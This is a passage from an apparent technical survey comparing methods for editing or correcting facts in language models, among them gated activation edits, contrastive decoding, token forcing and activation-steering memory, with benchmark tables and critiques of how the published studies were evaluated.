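to its state h, where α is a learned strength. The sign lets the same vector push different states in opposite directions, depending on which way each one already leans.

A trained classifier serves as the gate. It compares learned projections of the states from a prompt that announces the new fact and from the bare question, and opens if their cosine similarity exceeds 0.5. The classifier took 12 GPU-hours to train for each model, and the rest of the system took 40. Zhong and colleagues trained both on one part of CounterFact and tested on another. They ran the baselines themselves, with these results for Llama-3.1-8B:

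| Method | Efficacy | Generality | Locality | Portability (MQuAKE) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REACT | 95.58% | 82.17% | 100% | 49.68% |
| GRACE | 100% | 1.02% | 100% | 18.19% |
| MEND | 97.6% | 59.5% | 98.2% | 45.36% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 99.8% | 0.49% | 38.38% |

(MEND trains auxiliary networks to predict weight changes.)

GRACE's scores result from a very narrow gate. In this trial, it acted at layer 27 with a radius of 1. The edit prompt reproduces the stored key exactly, so the gate opens and efficacy is 100%. A paraphrase normally produces an activation more than 1 away from the key, so the gate stays shut, the original model gives its old answer, and generality is close to zero. Questions about other subjects also fall outside the radius. Locality here is the share of answers that match the unedited model's, so a method that does nothing on these questions scores 100%.

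Suppose a paraphrase about the Eiffel Tower lies at a distance of 6 from the key and a question about the Louvre at 9. A radius of 1 excludes both, a radius of 7 includes only the paraphrase, and a radius of 10 includes both. Even with the same stored value, the three radii would produce scores that look like those of three different methods. By contrast, fine-tuning's weight change applies to every prompt. Its generality of 99.8% is of little use because it also changes almost every unrelated answer.

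REACT's classifier separates paraphrases from unrelated questions much better than a small fixed radius does. Zhong and colleagues claim that REACT's average score is at least 20 points higher than the second-best method's, but in their table the lead is about 7 points on Llama (81.86 against 75.17 for MEND) and about 18 points on Qwen2.5-7B.

Despite its locality of 100%, REACT also appears to affect other facts about the edited subject. EVOKE, a benchmark for edits that spread too far, includes questions about the same subject but a different relation. After an edit to Houston's twin city, for example, the model should still give Houston's location correctly. On such questions, Llama assigned the correct answer an average probability of 30.0% with REACT and 56.1% with GRACE. GRACE rarely acts on a new prompt, so its figure should be close to the unedited model's. Zhong and colleagues describe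 REACT's moderate probabilities as deliberate caution. A simpler explanation is that its gate often opens on questions about the edited subject, which CounterFact's neighbour questions can't detect.

### One small module for each fact

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs*, combine a trained write with a gate based on similarity. Their method, RILKE, changes the state at one middle layer, which is layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B:

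Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Ah + b − Rh)

R has four perpendicular rows of length 1, so Rh gives four coordinates of the state. The module replaces these coordinates with Ah + b and leaves the part of the state perpendicular to those rows unchanged. As written, the formula applies to the state from which the model predicts each token, so it can keep affecting a long answer, unlike a single write to the final state.

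Each fact has its own R, A and b. Training raises the probability of the full answer under teacher forcing. It also adds small random vectors to the state and penalises any resulting change in the output, because a paraphrase should produce a state near the original one. After 1,000 edits on Llama, this penalty raised the similarity between answers to paraphrased questions and the reference answers from 0.909 to 0.963.

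The gate stores the layer-15 state of every edited question. It compares a new question's state with all of them and runs the module of the closest match if the cosine similarity exceeds 0.9. The model's weights never change, so adding a fact doesn't alter the stored states.

Liu and colleagues ran their baselines with standard settings from EasyEdit, a shared software library. On UnKE, a dataset with long free-form reference answers, they scored the models' answers for overlap in wording (Rouge-L) and similarity in meaning, both out of 1. After 1,000 edits on Llama-3.1-8B, RILKE reproduced the reference answers to the original questions perfectly and had a word overlap of 0.882 on paraphrases. GRACE scored 0.763 on the original questions and 0.144 on paraphrases. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, was 63.3% before the edits, 62.2% with RILKE and 59.4% with GRACE.

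After 3,000 zsRE edits on Llama, GRACE had an efficacy of 46%, generality of 1% and locality of 100%, while RILKE had 99%, 71% and 94%. These results again show the effect of GRACE's gate. Two research groups have now independently found that GRACE almost never generalises to paraphrases. Its efficacy varied much more, from 46% here to 100% in the CounterFact trial, which is unsurprising because Yang and colleagues found that it depends strongly on the test.

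RILKE's gate sent over 93% of paraphrases to the right module and applied no module to over 98% of 5,000 MMLU questions. MMLU is an easy test for a gate because its questions look nothing like the edited ones. Liu and colleagues give a harder example, in which the edited question asks about Bae Geu-rin's achievements in fashion. Its similarity is 0.98 to a paraphrase and 0.93 to a question about William Watson's achievements in medicine. They present this as a success because the paraphrase is closer, but both scores are above the gate's threshold of 0.9. If there were no edit about Watson and no closer match in store, the gate would apply the Bae Geu-rin module to the Watson question. Such false matches may help explain why locality on zsRE is 94% on Llama and only 86% on Qwen2.5-7B.

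Storing 1,000 separate modules takes 96.1 MiB for Llama. Grouping similar facts into 306 shared modules reduces this to 29.4 MiB, but the similarity between the model's answers to paraphrased questions and the reference answers falls from 0.963 to 0.901. With one module, the model takes 5.68 seconds to generate 256 tokens, compared with 5.64 seconds for the original model.

### When nobody supplies the new answer

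Every method so far requires someone to know what the model should answer. *CoRect* argues that any edit aimed at a particular token requires this knowledge. If later layers pass the edit on unchanged, an edit of fixed length raises the target token's logit most when it points along that token's row of the unembedding matrix, and choosing that row requires knowing the token.

The paper applies the same reasoning to ROME and concludes that the vector ROME writes points approximately along the target's row. This does not follow, because ROME's search accounts for the later layers, which can transform the vector before it reaches the output. The search does need the target token, so the conclusion that ROME cannot correct a fact when the right answer is unknown still holds.

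CoRect's solution is to infer a target from a retrieved passage, in four steps:

1. It runs the model with the full prompt and with the instructions alone, and decodes the last few layers of both runs with the logit lens.
2. It ranks tokens by how much their log-probability rises when the question and passage are present.
3. Among the top candidates, it favours tokens that appear in the passage and receive a lot of attention there.
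4. It finds the feed-forward blocks whose output lowers the chosen token's logit and removes that part of their output.

In the toy model from earlier, the row for "Paris" is (2, 0), so a block that adds (−1, 0.5) to the stream lowers the logit of "Paris" by 2. CoRect adds (1, 0), so the block's net contribution is (0, 0.5), which leaves that logit unchanged. At a higher strength, the correction raises the logit above its value before the block.

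The method is based on an observation about 500 questions from Natural Questions in which the passage conflicted with the model's memory. In 282 of them, the correct token ranked first at some layer but was not the final prediction. This makes it plausible that later layers suppress the correct token. However, checking every layer gives the token many chances to rank first, and some changes in rank may, according to the paper, reflect legitimate reasoning.

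NQ-Swap tests conflicts between a passage and the model's memory by replacing the answer in each passage with another entity. In the CoRect paper's own tests, CoRect raised exact-match accuracy from 70.5% to 80.2% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 60.7% to 79.3% in Llama-3-8B. Context-aware decoding, which changes only the output scores, reached 79.4% on Qwen and 80.1% on Llama, so most of the improvement on this dataset doesn't require an internal edit. CoRect's advantage was clearer on the average of six datasets, where it beat context-aware decoding by 5.1 points on Qwen and 1.9 on Llama.

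In a separate comparison, CoRect did better when it edited activations than when it forced the model to output the chosen token. In one example, forcing the token turned "Cliff Richard" into "Ciff Richard", whereas editing activations produced the right name. With a moderate edit, the model can still output a different token if the target is badly chosen. But CoRect takes its target from the passage, and NQ-Swap's passages are deliberately false. A high score on NQ-Swap therefore shows that the model followed the passage, which is a different task from recovering the truth.

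### Steering towards the errors a model avoids

An intervention can also use a direction that separates a model's successes from its failures, which requires no target token. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tried this on medical triage, using 400 short patient cases. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recognised 65 of the 144 cases that needed urgent action. A linear probe on the model's internal states separated urgent from benign cases with an area under the ROC curve of 0.982, meaning that it scores a random urgent case above a random benign one 98.2% of the time.

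One study tested four interventions, two of which gave no useful result. In Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through named medical concepts, changing the concepts linked to the hazard corrected 17 of 85 missed cases but made the model miss 25 of the 47 it had caught. Changing random concepts did about as well. In Qwen, a sparse autoencoder trained to break the model's internal states into a large set of features yielded 3,695 features associated with hazards. Setting the top 20 to their average level in correctly recognised cases changed no outcomes.

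The other two interventions added a vector at Qwen's last token, pointing from the average state for missed hazards towards the average for recognised ones. The table shows their results with vectors of different strengths:

| Layer | Strength | Missed hazards corrected | Recognised hazards lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 | 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| 23 | 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| 23 | 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

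At strength 1, a random direction corrected 7 missed hazards, so the choice of direction made no visible difference. Some of these changes may come from the decoding method, because Basu and colleagues sampled the baseline answers at a temperature of 1 but used greedy decoding for the steered runs.

They conclude that the model encodes the right judgement but that steering cannot reliably turn it into action. The probe is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 urgent cases, while 188 of the 256 benign ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only whether a physician or a patient wrote the text would have an area under the ROC curve of about 0.83. The probe also used activations averaged over all the input tokens, whereas the steering vector changed only those at the last token, which may not have contained the same information.

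The apparent contrast with *CoRect* is partly due to how the two papers count results. At strength 10, the steering vector recognised a net 15 more hazards, raising the detection rate from 45% to 56%. *CoRect* reports a gain of just under 10 points on NQ-Swap, with a Qwen model of the same size, as a success, whereas Basu and colleagues emphasise that 76% of the misses remained. Their counts of corrected and lost hazards also leave out the benign cases, so a vector that made the model call everything urgent would be counted as correcting every miss.

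The tasks also differ. CoRect can usually find the answer in the passage, and it chooses a new target at every step. The triage vector is the same for an overdose, a drug interaction and an obstetric emergency, and it has to change the judgement expressed in a free-text reply. Basu and colleagues also tested the vector on the same 144 hazards they used to calculate it, so it could perform worse on new patients.

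## Benchmark trials of logit and token interventions

A method that changes output scores does not have to choose a layer and position, but it still has to choose which tokens to favour. Many published methods compare two sets of predictions for the same step and favour the tokens that do better in one set than in the other. If the two sets differ only in whether the prompt states a new fact, the comparison amplifies the effect of a fact that someone has already supplied. Other comparisons do not require the answer to be supplied, but their results have been weaker.

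### Amplifying a fact stated in the prompt

IKE, a common baseline, states the new fact in the prompt and adds demonstrations of how to use such a fact. Sometimes the model still gives the old answer, which Bi, Wang and colleagues (2024) call "stubborn knowledge" in *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge*. They told Llama-2-7B-Chat that the official language of France is English, then asked for the official language of Marcellin Champagnat's country. The statement raised the logit of "English" from 12.2 to 17.1 and lowered that of "French" from 19.3 to 17.6, so "French" remained ahead by about 0.5.

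Their method, DeCK, runs the model with and without the new fact in the prompt and scores each candidate token w as

score(w) = log p_edit(w) − γ · log p_orig(w)

Without the new fact, the logit for "English" was 7.06 lower than the logit for "French". With γ at 0.2, the subtraction raises "English" by 1.41 relative to "French", which turns its deficit of 0.52 into a lead of 0.9.

Before the contrast, DeCK also raises the logits of tokens that resemble words in the stated fact, which amounts to a logit bias. It then rules out any token whose boosted probability is too far below that of the leading token. Otherwise, a word that is unlikely with the fact but extremely unlikely without it could be chosen. DeCK adds the chosen token to both runs, so they continue from the same answer.

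Bi and colleagues tested DeCK on MQuAKE and on MQuAKE-Hard, a subset from the paper on DeepEdit, which constrains decoding in a different way. The prompt contained the edits needed for each question:

| Model | ROME, MQuAKE | IKE, MQuAKE | IKE with DeCK, MQuAKE | IKE, Hard | IKE with DeCK, Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 18.2% | 85.4% | 91.3% | 88.9% | 98.6% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 39.4% | 63.8% | 84.6% | 55.2% | 89.7% |
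| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 14.5% | 31.6% | 54.7% | 14.3% | 45.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 28.1% | 34.1% | 46.7% | 15.6% | 19.2% |

The gains are large but depend on γ. The Llama-2 results use γ = 0.2, the best of three values that Bi and colleagues tried on MQuAKE itself. At 0.5, the 13B model scored 48.5%, well below IKE alone. The gains also shrink when the system has to retrieve the relevant edits from a store of all the edits. There, DeCK raised IKE's accuracy on Llama-2-7B-Chat only from 20.7% to 22.4%. It helped more, from 32.6% to 43.1%, with MeLLo, which splits a question into sub-questions and checks each answer against the stored edits. DeCK also made generation about 1.6 times slower because it runs two sequences.

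DISCO, from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Outdated Issue Aware Decoding for Reasoning Questions on Edited Knowledge*, also contrasts the edited model with the original, but it subtracts probabilities instead of logarithms:

Δ(w) = p_edit(w) − p_orig(w)

score(w) = p_edit(w) + α · Δ(w)

DISCO then sets Δ to zero for any token that has a positive Δ and appears in either of two lists. The first list contains the tokens of the original model's answer to the question, which DISCO treats as outdated. The second contains the tokens of the edit's target and matters when the question asks about a consequence of the edit.

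Suppose the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome and the question is which country the tower is in. The original model gives "France" a probability of 60%, "Italy" 5% and "Rome" 5%, and the edited model gives them 40%, 25% and 30%. With α at 1, the value used in the experiments, the plain contrast scores them 20, 45 and 55, so the model answers "Rome". The cap keeps "Rome" at 30, so the model answers "Italy" instead.

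Sun and colleagues edited Llama-2-7B through the prompt, as IKE does, and added a paraphrase of the new fact. Their portability questions require one step of reasoning from the edit. The table gives the token overlap with the expected answer (F1), followed by the share of exact matches in brackets:

| Measure | ROME | IKE | DISCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zsRE, efficacy | 75.3 (64.3%) | 99.8 (99.7%) | 99.0 (98.2%) |
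| zsRE, locality | 97.2 (90.7%) | 56.3 (22.1%) | 62.6 (31.0%) |
| zsRE, portability | 37.3 (2.9%) | 50.9 (10.9%) | 63.9 (33.5%) |
| CounterFact, efficacy | 83.2 (77.3%) | 99.4 (99.3%) | 91.9 (90.4%) |
| CounterFact, locality | 90.3 (88.3%) | 25.9 (17.8%) | 19.1 (9.8%) |
| CounterFact, portability | 33.2 (0%) | 38.1 (0%) | 39.4 (0%) |

On zsRE, DISCO tripled the share of exactly correct answers to the reasoning questions. Removing both caps lowered portability F1 only from 63.9 to 62.0, so most of the 13-point lead over IKE comes from the contrast, the added paraphrase or both. On CounterFact, no method answered any reasoning question exactly right, so DISCO's small lead in F1 reflects only a few more correct tokens.

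### What the contrast does to unrelated questions

Both methods lack a gate, and their scoring rules can damage locality. Suppose the prompt includes the edit "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", but the question is about the Louvre. Without the edit, the model assigns 90% to "Paris" and 1% to "Rome". With it, "Paris" has 60% and "Rome" 25%, so the model still answers correctly. DeCK at γ = 0.2 divides each word's probability with the edit by its probability without it raised to the power 0.2, which gives scores of 0.613 for "Paris" and 0.628 for "Rome". The answer therefore changes to "Rome", even before DeCK's extra boost for words in the edit.

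DISCO would keep "Rome" at 25 but cut "Paris" from 60 to 30. Its rule is based on the assumption that the original model's answer is out of date, whereas locality requires keeping that answer. Bi and colleagues did not measure locality for DeCK. DISCO's low scores in the table mostly come from putting the edit in every prompt, since IKE also scores low. DISCO scored higher than IKE on zsRE, but when Sun and colleagues applied DISCO, the average probability of the original answers to unrelated questions fell slightly, from 58.0% to 56.5%. They suggest adding a classifier as a gate.

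### With and without a passage

Context-aware decoding uses the same kind of contrast when nobody has marked a fact as correct. Huang writes the score for many contrastive methods in a common form:

score(w) = a · log p₊(w) − b · log p₋(w)

In context-aware decoding, p₊ is the prediction with a retrieved passage and p₋ is the prediction without it. The weights a and b set how strongly the passage affects the output.

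Take a passage with a misprint that dates the opening of the Eiffel Tower to 1899 instead of 1889. Suppose each year is one token and these three are the only candidates. With a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, softmax turns the scores into the probabilities in the last column:

| Year | Without the passage | With the passage | After the contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1889 (correct) | 80% | 55% | 28% |
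| 1899 (misprint) | 5% | 40% | 70% |
| 1890 | 15% | 5% | 2% |

Given a passage that misprints 1889 as 1899, the model still answers 1889 under ordinary greedy decoding. Contrasting its predictions with and without the passage favors 1899, because the passage raised that answer's probability from 5% to 40%, and the model now copies the error. The new answer is wrong but scores higher on faithfulness to the passage. Because the contrast measures only how much the passage changed the prediction, the same calculation would have corrected the answer if the passage had been right and the model's memory wrong.

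This also explains why context-aware decoding did so well on the deliberately false passages of NQ-Swap in the *CoRect* comparison. Huang recommends testing such methods on correct passages, misleading passages and passages that omit the answer. A variant called contrastive decoding with abstention adds a third prompt that tells the model to decline to answer. It mixes the logits from memory, passage and refusal according to the model's confidence, so the model can refuse when neither memory nor the passage seems usable, although it can still be confident in a source that is wrong.

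### Late layers against early layers

DoLa needs neither a passage nor a second prompt. It applies the unembedding to an earlier layer ℓ as well as to the last layer L, and scores each token by the change between them:

score(w) = log q_L(w) − log q_ℓ(w)

Here q_L and q_ℓ are the token probabilities at the two layers. At every step, DoLa picks the candidate layer whose predictions differ most from the final layer's. It keeps only tokens whose final-layer probability is at least a set fraction of the highest. The idea is that factual knowledge enters in the later layers, so the probability of a correct answer should grow more between the two layers than that of an answer that is only plausible.

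The original DoLa paper tested only the first Llama family. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on ten models from seven families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and FACTOR, in which the model must prefer the true continuation of a news text.

They also found a flaw in the original scoring. The original evaluation added up differences of two logarithms over the tokens of an answer as if they were log-probabilities, but they must first be rescaled with a softmax. Without this step, the total can reward or penalise an answer for its length. For Llama-7B, the original paper reported that DoLa raised the normalised probability of the correct answers from 0.41 to 0.64. With the softmax, it rose to 0.52.

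That is still a substantial gain, but it did not carry over to most other models. The share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first rose in only two of the ten models, Llama-7B (26% to 32%) and Pythia-6.9B (23% to 26%). It stayed the same in five and fell in three, most in Qwen2-72B (44% to 39%). On FACTOR, Llama-7B improved from 58% to 63%, while Pythia fell from 51% to 48% and no other model changed by more than a point. These results use the best settings Da Silva and colleagues found for each model, so an ordinary user would probably do no better.

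Their explanation is that correct and incorrect answers start to gain probability at the same layer. If both have a probability of 0.1% in the earlier layer, subtracting the logarithm of that probability adds the same amount to both scores and leaves their order unchanged. The contrast helps only if the earlier layer already favours the wrong answer.

### A controlled comparison on instruction-tuned models

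Most of the early gains came from base models that answered few questions truthfully and so had a lot of room to improve. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, examined how much of these gains remains in models trained to follow instructions. The study covers 15 methods and five models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, though not every combination. It uses TruthfulQA with free-form answers, HaluEval QA (which tests for invented answers) and TriviaQA (general knowledge).

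On TruthfulQA, a language model judged whether each answer was truthful, whether it was informative, and whether it was both. The combined score matters because "I have no comment" is truthful and useless. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 100 questions:

| Method | Truthful | Informative | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 66% | 69% | 59% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.3 | not reported | not reported | 61% |
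| DoLa, best of seven settings | 65% | 67% | 58% |
| Inference-time intervention, best strength | 68% | 65% | 56% |
| Contrastive decoding, weight 0.5 | 93% | 61% | 57% |
| Learned logit adapter | 68% | 72% | 60% |
| Self-critique in a second pass | 75% | 83% | 71% |

With only 100 questions, a difference of a point or two could easily be noise. The adapter's small lead over greedy decoding reversed when the test used all 817 questions, with the adapter scoring 59.1% and greedy decoding 61.1%. That difference could also be noise, since its 95% interval (−4.9 to +1.1 points) includes zero. Self-critique kept a clear advantage, but it shrank from 12 points to 3.1.

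The adapter is a network of 2.3 million parameters that adjusts the logits at each step. Its behaviour suggests why it achieved so little. Over 2,946 generated tokens, it changed the selected token at 15.3% of positions, and the changes were spread evenly through the answers. A correction of fact should mostly change names, dates and numbers, but 53% of the changed tokens were function words such as "the" or "of". The adapter has a gate meant to limit it to risky positions, but the gate's average value was 0.997 out of 1, so it was almost always fully open.

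In this study, contrastive decoding subtracts the logits of a weaker model. Raising the weight of the subtraction from 0.1 to 2.0 increased the share of truthful answers from 84% to 93% but cut the share of informative answers from 76% to 42%. The combined score fell from 66% to 40%. Sun concludes that the method makes the model more cautious without making it more accurate. However, the 66% at the lowest weight is higher than the 59% for greedy decoding. If both figures come from the same questions, a weak contrast may have helped, which would conflict with the paper's claim that no earlier method beat sampling at a temperature of 0.3.

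The choice of judge affected the scores more than most of the methods did. On the same 100 questions, the adapter beat greedy decoding by 1 point with Llama-3.3-70B as judge, lost by 3 when the same judge had a different prompt, and lost by 21 with Qwen-235B as judge. Training on TruthfulQA data may also have inflated results. The adapter gained 7.5 points when 27% of the benchmark was in its training data and 1 point when none was. But it lost 1.5 points in another experiment in the same paper, also with 27% overlap, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

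TriviaQA is the benchmark closest to the task of correcting ordinary facts. The adapter lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 75.6% to 74.2% and left Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's almost unchanged. Asking the models to reason step by step raised Llama's accuracy to 81.2% and Qwen's from 62.8% to 78.8%. Sun reimplemented DoLa and inference-time intervention because their official code does not support Llama 3, so the DoLa result is more convincing when considered together with Da Silva and colleagues' result.

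### Writing a correct fact into the model's reasoning

When a model reasons at length before answering, an operator can also stop it partway through, write a correct statement into its reasoning and let it continue. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, tested this with factual questions about RFCs, the documents that specify internet protocols. The models' errors included inventing a title for RFC 3866 and then reasoning from it. In other cases, the question contained three false claims and the model failed to correct them all.

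Researchers took 40 faulty chains of reasoning and located the first false statement in each. A second model wrote a correction in the style of the chain, opening with something like "Hmm". The researchers inserted the correction before, at or after the false statement, deleted everything after the correction, and had a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 write the rest. Human reviewers then checked whether the new reasoning used the correction and whether the answer still contained errors.

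The model accepted 71.8% of the insertions, but only 22.5% of cases ended without the original error. In some chains, the model accepted the correction and dropped one false claim but kept another. In others, it rejected the correction and then made new mistakes. Insertions made earlier in a chain changed the subsequent reasoning more than those made later. The model rewrote everything after the insertion, so leftover text from the old continuation can't have caused the failures. The question and the earlier reasoning remained, including any false claims in them.

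Even 22.5% may overstate the corrections' effect. The comparison was with the original chain, so it doesn't show how often the model would have recovered by starting again from the same point. Lu and colleagues kept questions with false claims only if at least four of five sampled answers failed, so a fresh attempt could have succeeded up to a fifth of the time without any correction.

Forcing a fact into the text evidently does not ensure that the rest of the answer agrees with it. This fits the results for multi-token names, which the model often began correctly but completed incorrectly. An answer about a protocol may depend on several facts, and the operator supplied only one.

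### Replacing decisions in mathematical reasoning

Token forcing has worked much better in mathematics, where the forced tokens did not have to supply a missing fact. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) paired a small base model, Qwen3-0.6B, with Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode. Both models predict every next token. The larger model generates the token only when the difference between their predictions is above a fixed threshold and also high relative to the preceding few tokens. The small model then continues from that token.

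The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems:

| What generates the text | Share of tokens from the 8B model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B base model alone | 0% | 13.0% |
| 8B model replaces tokens at random | 25% | 26.4% |
| 8B model replaces the opening tokens | 25% | 25.7% |
| 8B model replaces tokens with high disagreement | about 4% | 29.1% |
| 8B model replaces tokens with high disagreement | about 13% | 52.4% |
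| 0.6B model trained to reason | 0% | 43.4% |
| 8B model alone | 100% | 78.1% |

Choosing the right positions mattered more than replacing many tokens. Words used to plan the next step or start a check made up 1.9% of the small model's tokens but 33.3% of the replacements. In one example, the larger model inserted a short check at an ambiguous clause in a word problem, and the small model then did the arithmetic correctly.

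The gate can open again whenever the small model goes wrong, which is an advantage over Ruscio and Thompson's single edit to the first token. Continuing from a planning word is also less demanding for the model. A small model may be able to redo a sum after "wait", but no planning word will supply a fact such as where George Rankin worked. The experiment was also not meant to save compute, because the 8B model has to make a prediction at every step and could have written the whole answer.

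### The same words inline or in a new turn

A model might ignore a correction because it appears to be part of the model's own reasoning. Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested this on competition mathematics in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*. They cut failed solutions by Qwen3-4B at ten evenly spaced points, added a short text and sampled 16 continuations from each cut. When the text continued the model's own output, "wait", "hmm", "turtle" and an instruction to solve the problem differently all gave similar success rates, close to the rate with no added text.

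The same words worked considerably better when Jeon and colleagues ended the model's turn and put the words in a new user message. Special tokens mark each turn in a chat, and chat models are trained to respond to what a user writes, whereas they simply continue the text in their own turn.

The full method, UPTURN, trains one small network to choose where to cut and another to decide which solutions need correcting. The new message always reads "Resolve this concisely." Average accuracy over four models and six benchmarks rose from 37.1% with ordinary sampling to 55.3% with UPTURN, but these figures do not compare UPTURN with inline insertion. Because the model is told to be concise and the total length is capped, some of the gain may come from solutions that would otherwise have run out of tokens.

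Lu and colleagues inserted their corrections inline, the format that failed in the mathematics experiment, so facts about RFCs might have had more effect in a new user turn. But the instruction in UPTURN contained no facts, and a model that follows a user's request to try again may still not use a fact that the user supplies.

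## The same facts held in activations, prompts and weights

Most experiments so far test one way of supplying a fact, each with its own facts, models and scoring rules, so their success rates are hard to compare. Two studies keep the facts the same and vary how the model receives them. Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, compared vectors with text in the prompt and found that models almost never made proper use of a fact stored as a vector. Zhao and Wu (2026), in *TASK Memory*, compared notes in the prompt, weight edits and vectors, and got their best results on single facts by adding vectors to a note. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Jumle used vectors to store the fact, while Zhao and Wu's best results came from using them alongside a note.

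### Replaying a statement as a vector

Jumle tested whether an assistant could remember what a user had said in an earlier conversation without seeing the text again. The study used Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B and 41 short statements, such as "My dog's name is Pepper" and "I can't stand jazz music". Twelve are facts: seven names of people and pets, a job, a favourite colour, a home town, a first language and a university.

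Jumle turned a statement into a vector by running the model twice, once on the statement followed by an ordinary user message and once on the message alone. The stored vector, called a shift, is the difference between the residual streams of the two runs, averaged over the message's tokens with more weight on those where the model was less certain of the next word. Each statement has three such messages and so three shifts.

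The store is a matrix that maps keys to values, as in ROME. Here the key summarises the topic of the message, and the value is the recorded shift, used without optimisation. In a later conversation that no longer contains the statement, the program computes a key from the user's text. If that key is close enough to a stored key, the gate opens and the program adds the recalled shift, multiplied by a strength α, at three late layers (20, 21 and 23 of the 24 in the smaller model). While the gate stays open, the program adds the shift at every position, including those of the reply.

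For each fact, two prompts needed the fact without asking for it, such as a request for a birthday message to the user's sister. A reply counted as clean use if it was coherent and treated the correct value as a fact about the user. Clean use peaked at α = 1, reaching 15% for the 2B model and 12% for the 9B model, compared with 96% and 98% when the statement was in the prompt. Zhao and Wu therefore summarize the paper accurately as at most 15% against 96–98%, though the results cover only 12 facts.

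Stronger writes made the models mention the fact more often, but not use it. At α = 2, 89% of the 2B model's replies and 86% of the 9B model's mentioned the fact without using it cleanly, mostly repeating it in loops. Asked for the dog's name, the model began "I Pepper Pepper Pepper". At lower strengths it usually replied that it didn't know.

Jumle ran four controls at α = 2. Three kept the gate and replaced the shift with a random vector of the same length, the shift for another statement, or a shift recorded from a neutral sentence. None of these produced the target word, so the shift contains something specific to the fact. The fourth kept the shift and removed the gate. On 50 unrelated prompts, about 98% of replies matched the unmodified model's token for token with the gate, but only 6% (2B model) and 10% (9B model) did without it.

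The models could not reason from the stored facts either. On yes/no questions such as "Is my dog called Pepper?", balanced so that guessing gives 50% accuracy, they reached 94% with the fact in the prompt. Without the fact in the prompt, they answered "no" to every question, and the stored shift never improved their accuracy. In the 9B model at α = 2, the shift raised the score of "yes" whether or not "yes" was correct.

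The main judge was Qwen3.5-9B, which graded its own replies and those of a smaller related model. Jumle had four other models relabel all 34,200 replies, but excluded one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, because it marked 92% of the fact replies as using the fact when nearly half of those didn't contain the word. The result for facts still held under all the remaining judges, but the planned check by human readers never took place.

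### Why more strength did not help

Jumle's explanation is that attention computes a statement's effect anew for each question, whereas a stored shift is a fixed average of that effect. Suppose a message has 12 tokens, and the statement about Pepper moves the state by 6 units towards "Pepper" at one token and not at all at the rest. With equal weights, the average is 0.5 units. Restoring the 6 units where the name belongs requires multiplying the average by 12, which also adds 6 units at every other token, so the model writes "Pepper" everywhere. A preference such as vegetarianism pushes most answers about food in a similar direction, so averaging removes less of its effect.

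The logit lens gives some support for this. When the shift for a fact was projected through the unembedding, the right word ranked in the top ten only in about the last sixth of the network. Halfway through the network, the word's median rank was about 70,000 out of 248,000. The lens is unreliable in early layers, but the shift seems to have contained a word to output.

*Prometheus Mind* (Wind, 2026) reports the same loops in a memory built for Qwen3-4B. Replacing late-layer states with embeddings of a fact produced "Mark Mark Mark". A later design, which supplied the fact as an extra key and value for attention at layer 35 of 36, also looped until Wind restricted it to the first generated token. Wind made these observations during development, not in a controlled experiment, but they fit the arithmetic of repeating one write at every step.

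### Preferences survived better than facts

Fifteen of Jumle's statements express broad leanings, such as being vegetarian or having a tight budget. The judge scored each reply from −1 (its recommendations go against the trait) to +1 (they fit it), with 0 for incoherent text. At α = 1, the shift raised the average by 0.20 in the 2B model and 0.11 in the 9B model. Putting the same statements in the prompt raised it by 0.72 and 0.81. At α = 2, the judge found 61% and 41% of the replies incoherent, and the gain was no longer statistically clear, so the claim that leanings transfer failed Jumle's preregistered test. Judges from other model families marked fewer replies incoherent, and their majority vote put the gains at α = 2 at 0.36 and 0.28. Preferences for a single thing, such as a favourite genre, barely changed the replies at any strength.

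For dislikes, the direction of the effect depended on what Jumle subtracted when recording the shift. For "I can't stand jazz music", subtracting a run with the opposite statement ("I'm a huge jazz fan") gave a vector that moved replies away from jazz. Subtracting the average over similar statements about other genres, such as rock and classical, moved replies towards jazz instead, and the 9B model recommended Miles Davis and Bill Evans. Averaged over the seven or eight dislikes, the change was about +0.24 with the opposite statement and about −0.38 with the alternatives. Subtracting a run with no statement also moved replies in the wrong direction.

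The models apparently represent the topic of such a sentence much more strongly than the negation, so subtracting one run from the other leaves the topic unless both runs share it. For facts, Jumle subtracted only the run with no statement, so the study doesn't show whether subtracting "My dog's name is Rocky" would have left a more useful vector for Pepper. REACT instead contrasts sentences that name the old and new objects.

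### A note, a weight edit and a pair of vectors

Zhao and Wu's system, TASK, is meant for agents that store notes about facts that have changed. The model may ignore a note and give the old answer, or it may apply the note to the wrong subject.

TASK gives each fact a text note, a removable weight edit and two steering vectors. The weight edit follows ROME and changes the feed-forward block in layer 6 of Qwen3-8B.

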